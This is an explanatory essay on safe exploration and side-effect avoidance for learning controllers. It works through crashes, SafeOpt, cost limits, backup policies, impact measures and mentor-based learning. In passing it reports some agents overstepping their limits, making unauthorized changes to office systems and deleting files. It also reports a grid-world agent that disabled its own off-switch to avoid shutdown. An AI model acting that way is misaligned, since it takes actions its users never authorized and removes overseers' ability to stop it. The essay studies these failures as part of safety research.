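People sometimes put two self-driving car accidents in this category. In one, on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

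On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the taxi over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

Both cars were following a policy that had already been chosen, not trying actions to learn their effects, and in both cases the software represented a person badly. Uber's car detected Herzberg but predicted her movements wrongly. Cruise's car lost track of the person underneath it. Less exploration would not have prevented either accident, though a better model of people might have prevented both.

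The companies were experimenting, though. Uber put an unfinished system on a public road to learn how it would perform, and Herzberg had not agreed to be part of the test. If the optimizer is the whole company, including its engineers, her death looks much more like harm from exploration. But the engineers knew that people cross roads, so ignorance of people doesn't explain her death well.

### No confirmed injuries from exploration

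There seems to be no well-known, confirmed case in which a learning controller in a plant, building or aircraft injured someone by taking an exploratory action. The X-15-3 crash comes closest, but the best evidence on the aircraft's adaptive gain suggests it was not such a case.

The most obvious explanation is that engineers restrict exploration. Google's learner could change each setting only a little at a time within a known range, ENEOS trained its controller in a simulator, and the Learn-to-Fly aircraft had nobody on board. In each case, even if the learner had no model of people, the engineers who set its limits did, and they had considered what could go wrong before it started.

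Learning on live equipment is also rare, both in industry and in buildings. ENEOS describes its 2022 test as the first reported case of AI directly controlling a chemical plant. Exploration, when it happens, is often very short. If exploring on that server floor had injured someone once an hour on average, Google's three hours would still have had a 5% chance of passing without an injury. The fences are a good reason to believe that the true risk was far lower, but the lack of injuries in those three hours is almost no additional evidence for it.

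Poor reporting could be hiding some cases, but probably not many deaths, because a fatal accident in a plant or an aircraft usually leads to an official investigation. NASA was still studying the X-15-3 crash nearly fifty years later. Milder harm is much easier to miss. An office worker with a headache is unlikely to suspect the ventilation controller, and an accident report that lists a valve as the cause may not record whether a learning controller was testing the valve at the time. Most accounts of deployments also come from the companies that ran them.

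Tight limits on what the controllers can try probably explain most of the good record in the deployments that engineers have described. The record is so thin because such deployments are rare. Neither the limits nor the rarity would protect people if companies started letting learners explore more widely, in many more buildings, with limits chosen mainly to protect the equipment.

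## Limits on what an optimizer may try

Engineers who already understood the equipment set the limits on Google's fans and ENEOS's valves. Researchers who study safe exploration look for ways to let a learner go beyond such fixed limits without doing unacceptable harm as it learns. The main methods work without a model of people, but they need a measurable sign of danger, a limit on that sign, and a way to predict, before the learner tries an action, whether it will break the limit.

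### A budget for harm

Much of this research starts from the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost and a limit *d* to the usual reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the problem as

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average and J_c(π) is the total cost it incurs on average, both discounted for delay. This has an advantage over a weighted penalty, because no amount of saved electricity can justify a cost above *d*.

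A limit on average cost still permits injuries. Suppose the fan controller's cost is the number of people who faint, and the limit *d* is 0.01 per day. Nobody faints under the old fan schedule. Turning the fans off for an afternoon saves the most electricity but has a 2% chance of making one person faint. The best policy within the limit turns the fans off on a random half of all afternoons, which causes an average of 2.5 fainting episodes over 250 working days. The optimizer uses the whole allowance because the risky action also saves the most electricity. The limit doesn't depend on who faints, so it could be the same person every time. Setting *d* to zero would rule out any action with even a tiny chance of making someone faint, which may leave nothing to try.

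The formula also applies only to the finished policy. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for these problems may break the limit during learning and meet it only at the end. If the controller takes 200 days to settle and turns the fans off on 80% of afternoons during that time, an average of 3.2 people will faint when the limit allowed 2. Safe exploration therefore requires J_c(π_n) ≤ d for the policy π_n in every round *n* of learning, including the first.

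Even this is a limit on an average, which Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) argue in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* isn't enough when a single violation can do damage. They require every step to stay within the limit with high probability, which is a much better fit for injuries. Their experiments allowed a 5% chance that the guarantee would fail at some point in a run. If a company put such a learner in 1,000 buildings, the guarantee would still allow violations in about 50 of them.

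### Growing a set of safe settings

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and others published in 2015, starts from a few settings that engineers already know to be safe and cautiously adds more. Suppose the controller can also adjust the damper that lets in outdoor air. Each damper position has a safety score, and the air is unhealthy if the score is below 0. The learner gets a noisy measurement of the score only at positions it tries. It then works as follows:

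1. It measures the score at the safe starting positions.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process produces an estimate for every position and a spread that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The spread is small near positions the learner has tried and large far from them.
3. The learner subtracts a multiple of the spread, here two, from each estimate. Positions that still score at least 0 form the safe set.
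4. Within the safe set, it considers positions that might be the best and positions whose measurement might bring new ones into the set. It picks whichever has the most uncertain score.
5. It tries that position, updates the model and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the learner has only tried positions around 30% open. At 40%, the estimate is 1.0 and the spread is 0.3. The cautious score is 1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the learner may try this position. At 80%, the estimate is 1.2, but the spread is 0.7 because the learner has tried nothing nearby. The cautious score is 1.2 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2, so the learner doesn't try 80%, even though the estimate there is higher.

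After trials at 50%, 60% and 70%, the spread at 80% might fall to 0.3. If the estimate is still 1.2, the cautious score is now 0.6 and the position passes. But if outdoor air brings in exhaust fumes, the estimate will probably have dropped by then, and the learner can rule out 80% without exposing anyone to the air at that position.

The original algorithm also uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change between positions. If the score at 40% is at least 0.4 and can't change by more than 0.05 per percentage point, every position within 8 points of 40% is safe.

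*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains that, with correct parameters, SafeOpt will very probably avoid every unsafe setting and find the best setting it can reach safely. If a better setting lies beyond a wide band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt may never reach it. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to multiple safety limits, for tuning robots. Other researchers have used SafeOpt-type methods to adjust deep brain stimulation. In medical uses, the score being optimized can be the patient's comfort, so the method can protect a person without a model of people, as long as someone measures how that person is doing.

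### A backup controller

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, but in many machines one action restricts what the next can achieve. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues addressed this problem for industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They call a step fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step won't follow.

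The main parts of their method are a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy returns the plant from an unfamiliar state to a safe one, and the plant's existing controller can often do this. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took an action and then handed over to the backup policy. The learner takes the action only if this estimate is above the threshold.

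They tested the method on a simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but the combustion chamber hums, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step, the controller can raise or lower the fuel *f* by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming *h* is then multiplied by 2*f* (with a minimum of *f*/5), so it can grow whenever *f* is above 0.5. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and a reward below −1 is fatal. Suppose the turbine is running at a fuel level of 0.95 with humming of 1, and the controller now reduces the fuel as fast as it can:

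| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.1 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 4.9 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7.3 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 10.3 | −2.15 |

The reward at step 0 is close to the maximum of 3.61, but it's already too late to save the turbine. A safety check based only on the current reward would miss this, so the safety function has to estimate whether the backup policy can still save the turbine.

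In two experiments, the learner took no fatal steps while exploring most of the states it could safely reach, and it collected enough data for another algorithm to find the best policy. But the method defines "fatal" by the reward, so it ignores any harm that the reward leaves out. For a fan controller rewarded only for saving electricity, a fatal step would be one that used too much electricity.

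### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel criticized this method for relying on a best estimate of what actions do and ignoring the estimate's uncertainty. Their own rule allows a learner to follow a policy only if, whenever someone recalled it, it would have at least a chosen probability of returning to its starting point. This replaces the assumption of ergodicity with a requirement on the learner.

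Suppose a rover can enter a valley with one way out, which is equally likely to be to the left or straight up. If the rover cannot recover from a wrong guess, it has only a 50% chance of returning, even though a way out exists. A rule that requires a 90% chance of returning forbids the trip. Checking this rule exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

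They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a map of Mars, 2 kilometers by 1. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could be a trap. They measured how much each version reduced uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
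| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so the rover learned more than twice as much under even the strictest rule. When the researchers applied the 98% rule to the best estimate alone, the rover did as badly as it had with no rule.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this idea with SafeOpt, so that a rover visits only places that pass the safety test and that it can return from.

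The rule protects only the learner's own ability to return, so, like ergodicity, it can miss permanent harm to people.

### Results from 2026

Wendl and colleagues combine a cost limit, *d*, with a cautious backup policy. Their learner keeps a running total of the cost. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If the sum reaches *d*, the backup policy takes over. Ignoring discounting, suppose *d* is 10 and the cost so far is 6. The learner goes ahead if the estimate is 3, but hands over if it is 5.

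They tested this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires, choosing its actions 60 times a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as it did with the cautious policy alone.

Vignola and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wendl's, used the same kind of car. Their algorithm checks each policy against many possible models of how the car moves, and accepts it only if its expected penalty is within the limit in every model. The algorithm started from recordings of real drives. A version that used the average prediction instead had higher penalties during training.

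*Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system* (Garg, Silvas and Willems) describes a learner that tuned the heat pump that cools the cabin of a real electric car, on a test bench in a climate chamber. The learner came within 2% of the best possible efficiency, and the method took 69% less calibration time than the usual process.

| Study | System | Amount of testing | Limit on | Violations during training |
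|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | Real model race car | 5 training runs | Expected cost, with tires as obstacles | None |
| Vignola and colleagues | Real model race car | 3 training runs | Expected energy lost in collisions | None |
| Garg and colleagues | Heat pump in a real car | 7 or 8 trials in each of 3 conditions | Refrigerant pressure | None |
| Murali and colleagues | Simulated Mars rover | One map | Slope of the ground | None, against 1 for an older method |

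(Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 squares certified as safe on a map of 1,600, so that count can't be right as stated.)

These are good results, but the tests were small. If a quarter of all training runs broke the limit, five runs in a row would still stay within it about 24% of the time. The race car experiments limited expected cost, so "no violations" doesn't mean that the car never hit a tire. The heat pump test was fairly easy. In all three conditions, the learner started within about 1 kelvin of the best setting and the nearest dangerous setting was more than 6 kelvin away, so there was little need to test settings near the danger.

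### Constants that nobody knows

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on subtracting a large enough multiple of the spread. In a formula that Fiedler and colleagues give, the multiplier is

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here *R* measures the noise, γ measures how much the learner could have learned so far, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. *B* is an upper bound on the safety score's norm, which measures how large and irregular the score is.

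Published versions of SafeOpt usually skip this calculation and set β to 2, 3 or 4. The guarantee has to hold for every setting at once, and two spreads may not be enough for that. If errors follow a bell curve, the estimate for any one setting is too high by more than two spreads about 2.3% of the time. With 30 independent settings, the chance of at least one such error is about 50%.

Fiedler and colleagues generated random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula needs a multiplier above 10. They ran SafeOpt on one of these functions 10,000 times with a multiplier of 2, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. The damper example above also uses a multiplier of 2, so its calculations don't guarantee anyone's safety. With a multiplier of 10, the score for the damper at 40% would be 1.0 − 10 × 0.3 = −2, and the learner wouldn't try that position.

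The correct formula doesn't solve the problem, because *B* depends on the function the learner is trying to learn. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers can't currently derive *B* from what they typically know about a machine. As long as safety depends on *B*, they therefore can't ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that a bound that is too high may make the learner overly cautious, while one that is too low may allow unsafe trials.

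Too much caution can almost completely stop a learner from exploring. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, simulated a simple machine whose true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. Their learner explored everything that any method could safely explore when it was given that value or 1.90, but only about 1% of that when it was given 2.00. They recommend starting with a high value and gradually lowering it, but never below the true one, which is difficult if nobody knows the true value.

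The race car studies have a similar weakness. Both sets of proofs assume a known bound on the norm, but the real cars used groups of neural networks instead of the Gaussian processes that Vignola and colleagues' guarantee relies on. The cars' clean records are therefore experimental evidence and do not prove that the next run will be safe.

Researchers have responded in two main ways. Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, a version whose safety doesn't depend on *B*, though it still needs a Lipschitz constant. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data, with statistical guarantees. They tested their method in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright.

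LoSBO seems the more convincing reply when engineers understand a machine well, because they can often work out how quickly its temperature or pressure could change. Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating the Lipschitz constant by experiment, since the experiments would have to be safe before the constant was known.

In a building, even this constant can depend on people. Twice as many people breathe out about twice as much CO2, so from the same starting airflow, each reduction in fan speed worsens the air about twice as much. If an engineer measures the constant with ten people in a room, the result will be about half the true value during a meeting of twenty.

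### A person no sensor detects

Even if every constant were known, someone would still have to decide what to limit. Yang and colleagues note that most safety filters, which replace a learner's unsafe actions before they reach the machine, rely on constraints that people designed. Hans and colleagues say that engineers can hardly write a safety function in advance. Their method learns one instead, but it learns from a reward and a threshold that someone chose. Vignola and colleagues say that without prior knowledge, nobody can certify any policy as safe.

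As with Google's fans and ENEOS's valves, the designer has to supply the knowledge about people, so a useful test of these methods is a case where the designer overlooked someone. Suppose the fan controller must keep CO2 below 1,000 parts per million at a sensor in the main office. An employee with asthma is working in an archive room on the same duct, with the door closed and no sensor inside. When the controller tries lower fan speeds, the air in the archive room gets dangerously stale while CO2 in the main office stays below the limit.

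- **Cost limit:** The cost depends on the sensor in the main office, so it stays at zero.
- **SafeOpt:** Each trial gives a good score, and the safe set grows to include speeds that leave the archive room without enough air. More data makes the learner more certain about the main office but tells it nothing about the archive room.
- **Backup policy:** The old fan schedule would help the employee, but no reading causes the controller to switch to it.
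- **Way back:** The fans can return to full speed at any time, so the controller satisfies the rule.

All four methods would record no violations. The 2026 hardware tests can't rule out this kind of failure, since their limits covered tires and refrigerant pressure. Garg and colleagues treat the number of passengers as an unknown disturbance, and their reward gave thermal comfort a weight of zero. The pressure could stay within its limit while a passenger overheated. (This was a reasonable choice for tuning a machine on a test bench, and the car's usual control system has a separate loop for the temperature of the cabin air.)

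A designer can set limits on actions as well as on sensor readings. If the controller must always send a minimum amount of air to every room, the employee is safe even though no sensor detects her. This wastes some electricity on empty rooms. It also requires an engineer to realize that people might use the archive room, but only once, and the controller never has to represent anyone. Such limits are probably enough when a machine has only a few possible actions and engineers can foresee where people will be. Uncertainty estimates can then let the learner explore more efficiently within those limits.

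The reply is weaker if the building's use changes after the engineer leaves, for example if someone turns a storage closet with no air supply into an office. It is weaker still for an optimizer with a huge range of actions. An engineer can consider every fan speed, but nobody can check in advance every command a software agent might write, so any list of forbidden actions will probably have gaps.

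## Penalties for changing the world

An optimizer's designers can subtract a penalty from its reward whenever an action makes a large or irreversible change to the world, whatever the change is. Researchers call the formula for this penalty an impact measure. It is meant to prevent side effects, which are changes the optimizer makes that its reward doesn't measure. The same formula applies if the optimizer breaks a vase, deletes a file or injures a bystander, so the designers don't have to list every forbidden action in advance.

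### Counting what can no longer happen

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build the penalty from two parts: a baseline, which is the state the world would otherwise be in, and a measure of how far the actual state is from it. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all N possible states *x*:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

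In the simplest version, R is 1 if the learner can reach *x* and 0 if it can't. A discounted version lowers R for states that take longer to reach. The learner's reward is *r* − β·d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot starts on square A of this grid and has to get to C, and each move costs 1 point:

| A (robot) | B (vase) | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The robot can go through B in two moves, breaking the vase, or around through D, E and F in four. The world has 11 possible states, because the robot can be on any of six squares with the vase broken, or on any of the five squares other than B with the vase intact. At the start, the robot can reach all 11. Once it steps on the vase, it can reach only the six with a broken vase, so the average loss is 5/11, or about 0.45. Stepping down to D loses nothing, because the robot can step back. The shortcut saves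 2 points, so the robot takes the detour if β is above 4.4.

The formula has no term for vases, so the answer would be the same if a person sat on B and the robot would permanently injure them.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), charges an action for changing how well the learner could pursue other goals. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), writes the reward as

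R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Here Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the learner could earn on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, *n* is the number of other goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The other goals can be random. On the grid, one can make a goal by giving each of the 11 states a random score between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a goal's value be the score of the best state the robot can still reach:

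| Goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after stepping on the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The average change is 0.2, so the robot takes the detour if λ is above 10. Goal 2 doesn't change because the robot can reach its best state, which has a broken vase, either way. The best state for a random goal has a 5/11 chance of being one with the vase intact, so five random goals give a 95% chance that breaking the vase is penalized. Turner and colleagues also found that five random goals were enough in their own experiments.

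### Early experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties on small grids and found that a penalty measured against a bad baseline can be worse than no penalty. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the relative reachability and AUP penalties applied if the dish was eaten, so the learner took it off the belt. In another grid, the learner earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the learner had never acted, several versions of the penalty led it to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. Without any penalty, the learner did well on both grids.

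A "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action only with skipping that action, solved both problems. Without a penalty, the learner pushed a box into a corner, leaving the box permanently stuck. Relative reachability and AUP, used with the stepwise baseline, also prevented this.

The 2019 AUP experiments used five grids, including one with a person pacing back and forth. An ordinary learner went straight to the goal and bumped into the person, while AUP avoided the collision. With 30 random goals and a perfect model for planning, AUP got the best result on all five grids. Relative reachability failed on two. In one of these, it disabled its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce what a machine can reach. AUP counts increases as well as decreases, so it charges for this too. (A model-free version of AUP failed this test, because it compared only one step ahead.)

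The 2020 experiments moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the learner disturbed them. They used just one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

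| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | Higher | 28% as large |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as large |
| Build gray patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as large |
| Build gray patterns while other cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as large |

These results are good evidence that a penalty can reduce damage nobody described to the learner, sometimes without lowering its reward. They are weaker evidence about harm to people, because the person in the 2019 grid was an object in the learner's state. Bumping into the person removed that object, which is the kind of change the formula measures.

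### Penalties for language-model agents

Language-model agents could benefit from penalties like these. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 office tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user hadn't authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked it to answer a customer's email. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls these successful runs "harmful success" when they cause unintended harm.

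Exact relative reachability isn't practical for these agents, because it requires checking every pair of states. A computer system described by only 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states and 10²⁴ pairs. Recent work has therefore mostly kept the penalty but changed what it measures:

- Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a version of AUP the fourth of five ranked objectives, below obeying people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. This is a theoretical design that he recommends for language-model assistants.
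- Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's other goals with scores from smaller language models. In a text adventure, one setting reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward.
- *POLAR* (2026) scores how well an agent could undo a tool call. A call with an exact inverse scores high, a call that another can only partly make up for scores lower, and a call with effects outside the system scores 0.
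- Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalize specific bad actions during training, such as deleting files recursively. On a test with real shell commands, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The small model they used rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty.

In the three tested systems, people or language models had to identify which changes were bad or hard to undo. The smaller models in the text adventure checked for harm, dishonesty and unfairness. POLAR depends on annotations of what each tool does, and Li and Shi's penalties depend on written rules. These systems are useful, but their designs largely drop the aim of protecting people without representing anything people care about.

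### Three hard cases

Suppose the fan controller turns the fans off for an afternoon and everyone on the floor gets a headache. The fans can restart and the air clears overnight, so every state is still reachable and undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty. Discounting adds very little. If each extra step lowers reachability by 1%, the reachability of a state that is now five steps away instead of four falls by only about 0.01. Turner and colleagues prove that AUP also gives only a small penalty to actions that are easy to reverse. Heavier discounting would increase the penalty, but in the 2019 grids it also penalized the learner heavily just for moving around.

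A lasting injury is irreversible, but like ergodicity, the penalty misses it if the controller's readings stay the same.

A change can also be large and harmless. Suppose a machine's job is to crush ten scrap parts in a room where one person works. Each part is whole or crushed, and the person is either unhurt or permanently injured, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. Crushing the first part makes half of them unreachable, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Injuring the person at the start would carry the same penalty. Crushing all ten parts carries a total penalty of 0.999. Only two states are then left, and injuring the person rules out one of them, which adds a penalty of only 0.0005.

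Krakovna and colleagues allow for intended changes, such as a robot breaking eggs to make an omelette, by making the reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. But in the scrap room, a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for crushing the first part would also outweigh the penalty for injuring the person, if the injury brought the machine as much reward.

In the third case, the system changes only what people know. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that isn't part of the system's stated objective. They simulated a robot that cooks in a kitchen and leaves before a person comes in. The person loses a point for every action and can't see into closed cupboards.

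In one test, a robot rewarded only for finishing quickly put the dishes away in a different cupboard. The person looked in the old one first and lost 7 extra points. A person who would only check one cupboard never found the dishes. In another test, the robot knocked over a wet-floor sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. In a third, the robot left a cupboard open, so the person correctly learned that there was food inside, ate it and got sick because the food had expired.

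Moving dishes or tipping over a sign is easy to reverse. Klassen and colleagues point out that relative reachability and AUP consider how an action affects the agent's own future abilities. Those abilities are the same whether or not the person saw where the dishes went. Klassen and colleagues' method avoided all of these losses by rewarding the robot for the person's future prospects, which requires a model of the person.

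### Who decides what counts as a change?

An obvious fix for the scrap room case is to give more weight to states in which a person is injured. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning such weights from human feedback. But the measure then depends on what people care about, and it was supposed to work without that information.

Daniel Filan raised this objection with Krakovna on his podcast, AXRP (2021). He gave the example of deliberately causing a hurricane that hits an important city, and asked how that differs from other changes, except that people care about it more. Krakovna agreed that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to the researcher Rohin Shah.

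The best reply is that a measure may need much less information about people than a full account of their values. Random goals protected the person in the grid, and in SafeLife a neural network produced a useful auxiliary goal that no one had chosen by hand.

This reply is partly right, but the designers of those worlds had already left out most of what doesn't matter. The vase grid has 11 states because its designer chose to record only the robot's position and the vase. A detailed description of a real room would also record the position of every speck of dust, and a measure that weighted all those states equally would mostly measure dust. The description of the world therefore contains human concepts, even though the optimizer may never have to predict what a person does or wants. A designer can supply this knowledge once, as with a minimum airflow for every room, but has to think of the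 right things to include.

### A penalty that stops everything

A designer can easily make a penalty that prevents every catastrophe an optimizer could cause by acting. If the optimizer can earn at most 1 point, a penalty of 2 points for any action will make it do nothing, which is safe as long as nobody depends on the optimizer. It is harder to find a penalty that prevents catastrophes and still allows useful work.

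Overman and Bayati's agent picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the agent's estimate of the action's usefulness, Δ is the measured difference from a safe default, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Suppose a useful action gains 6 points over the default and has a Δ of 2. The agent takes it only if λ is below 3. If a catastrophic action gains 100 points and has a Δ of 10, the agent avoids it only if λ is above 10, so no value of λ allows the first action and rules out the second. If the catastrophe gained only 20 points, any λ between 2 and 3 would work. The penalty can therefore separate the two only if the catastrophe gains less per unit of measured change than the useful action does. Overman and Bayati also prove that, under mild conditions, the agent chooses only the default once λ is large enough.

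Experiments have produced this paralysis. In the 2019 grids, AUP never reached the goal when λ was above 1, and in SafeLife a strong enough penalty made the learner stop moving. Li and Shi found that training on penalties alone reduced task success to zero in every run. Adding a reward for finishing the task prevented this "inaction trap".

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system does something useful. This works if the useful action becomes worthwhile before the catastrophic one. In the 100-point example, an engineer who lowered λ from 20 would reach the catastrophe at 10, before the useful action at 3. The list *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* adds that slowly lowering λ takes training time, and that getting useful work from a low-impact agent may be much harder.

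The SafeLife results are some evidence that the trade-off can be mild, since AUP's default setting kept 98% of the reward with just over half the side effects. But nothing in that game offered an enormous reward for a disaster. Overman and Bayati adjust λ automatically after each observed loss, and acknowledge that this is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### The first broken vase

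A penalty that makes the finished policy harmless may still not prevent harm during learning. The 2019 paper is concerned with the consequences of the optimal policy, and the 2020 paper warns that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training". Klassen and colleagues also define side effects in reinforcement learning as those of a fully trained policy.

The learner has to find out what it can't undo before the penalty can reflect it. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the learner starts by assuming that no state can be reached from any other, and corrects this as it moves around. On the vase grid, its first step onto the vase would receive the same penalty as its first step down to D, since it hasn't yet found a way back from either. It learns that it can return from D only by exploring further.

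AUP has the same problem. On the grid with the pacing person, the model-free learner acted at random for its first 4,000 episodes. In most SafeLife tasks, the penalty didn't apply for the first 1.1 million steps, while the system learned its auxiliary goal.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a method that penalizes hard-to-reverse actions during learning. At every step, it subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is the learner's current estimate of how reversible the action is. It also rolls back poor moves. Like periodic resets, rollback is practical in a simulator or on a computer with good backups, but not in an occupied office.

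## Asking a person before acting

A learner that has to find out by experience which actions it can't undo will probably do some permanent damage first, such as breaking a vase. A person who already knows that vases break could warn it, so researchers have given learners a mentor who can act in their place. The learner relies on the mentor's knowledge of danger instead of modeling the people it could hurt, but it has to work out when to ask for help.

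### Risks that multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turned this idea into a mathematical problem. In each round, the learner observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in that round. The learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

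Suppose the fan controller's payoff is 0.999 in every hour. The average is high, but the product over 1,000 hours is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of a catastrophe is 63%.

The usual standard in learning theory is that the average loss per round should fall to zero. A learner can meet it and still be a disaster. If the risk per round is 1/√T in a run of *T* rounds, the average risk falls from 1% at 10,000 rounds to 0.1% at a million, but a catastrophe is practically certain in both runs. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to fall to zero, where

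regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs).

The learner never observes a payoff, because in reality people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it behaves the same way whichever harms the payoffs count. One guarantee can therefore cover different harms to people whom the reward leaves out, such as asthma attacks and electrical fires, even if neither would change the electricity meter's reading. But the mentor's own choices must avoid those harms. If the mentor's payoff is 0.999 an hour, even a learner with no regret has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 hours.

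### When asking works

To learn from an answer, the learner has to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was right in situation *x′*, using it in situation *x* changes the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between the two. They call this local generalization. For example, if an engineer runs the fans at half speed for 20 people, half speed should be nearly as safe for 21.

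This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, a catastrophe becomes almost certain even though the mentor would have avoided it.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't use an answer about one section to infer anything about the rest. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and *L* equal to 1, the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries a risk of no more than 1 in 20,000, but the learner makes so many that its chance of getting through the million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

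The result changes if the mentor follows a rule that the learner could have learned in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. For example, an engineer might run the fans at full speed whenever more than a certain number of people are booked, and at half speed otherwise. An answer of "full" for 30 people then settles every larger number too. (The usual measure of difficulty is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the candidate rules can give every combination of answers. It is 1 here, because no such rule gives "full" for 10 people and "half" for 30. The theorem requires it to be finite and the situations not to be too concentrated on a few values, or else a stricter condition on the rules.)

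For such mentors, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall toward zero as the run gets longer:

1. The learner gives a weight to each candidate rule and picks one at random according to the weights.
2. Occasionally, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If there isn't one, it asks.
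4. If there is one, it acts.

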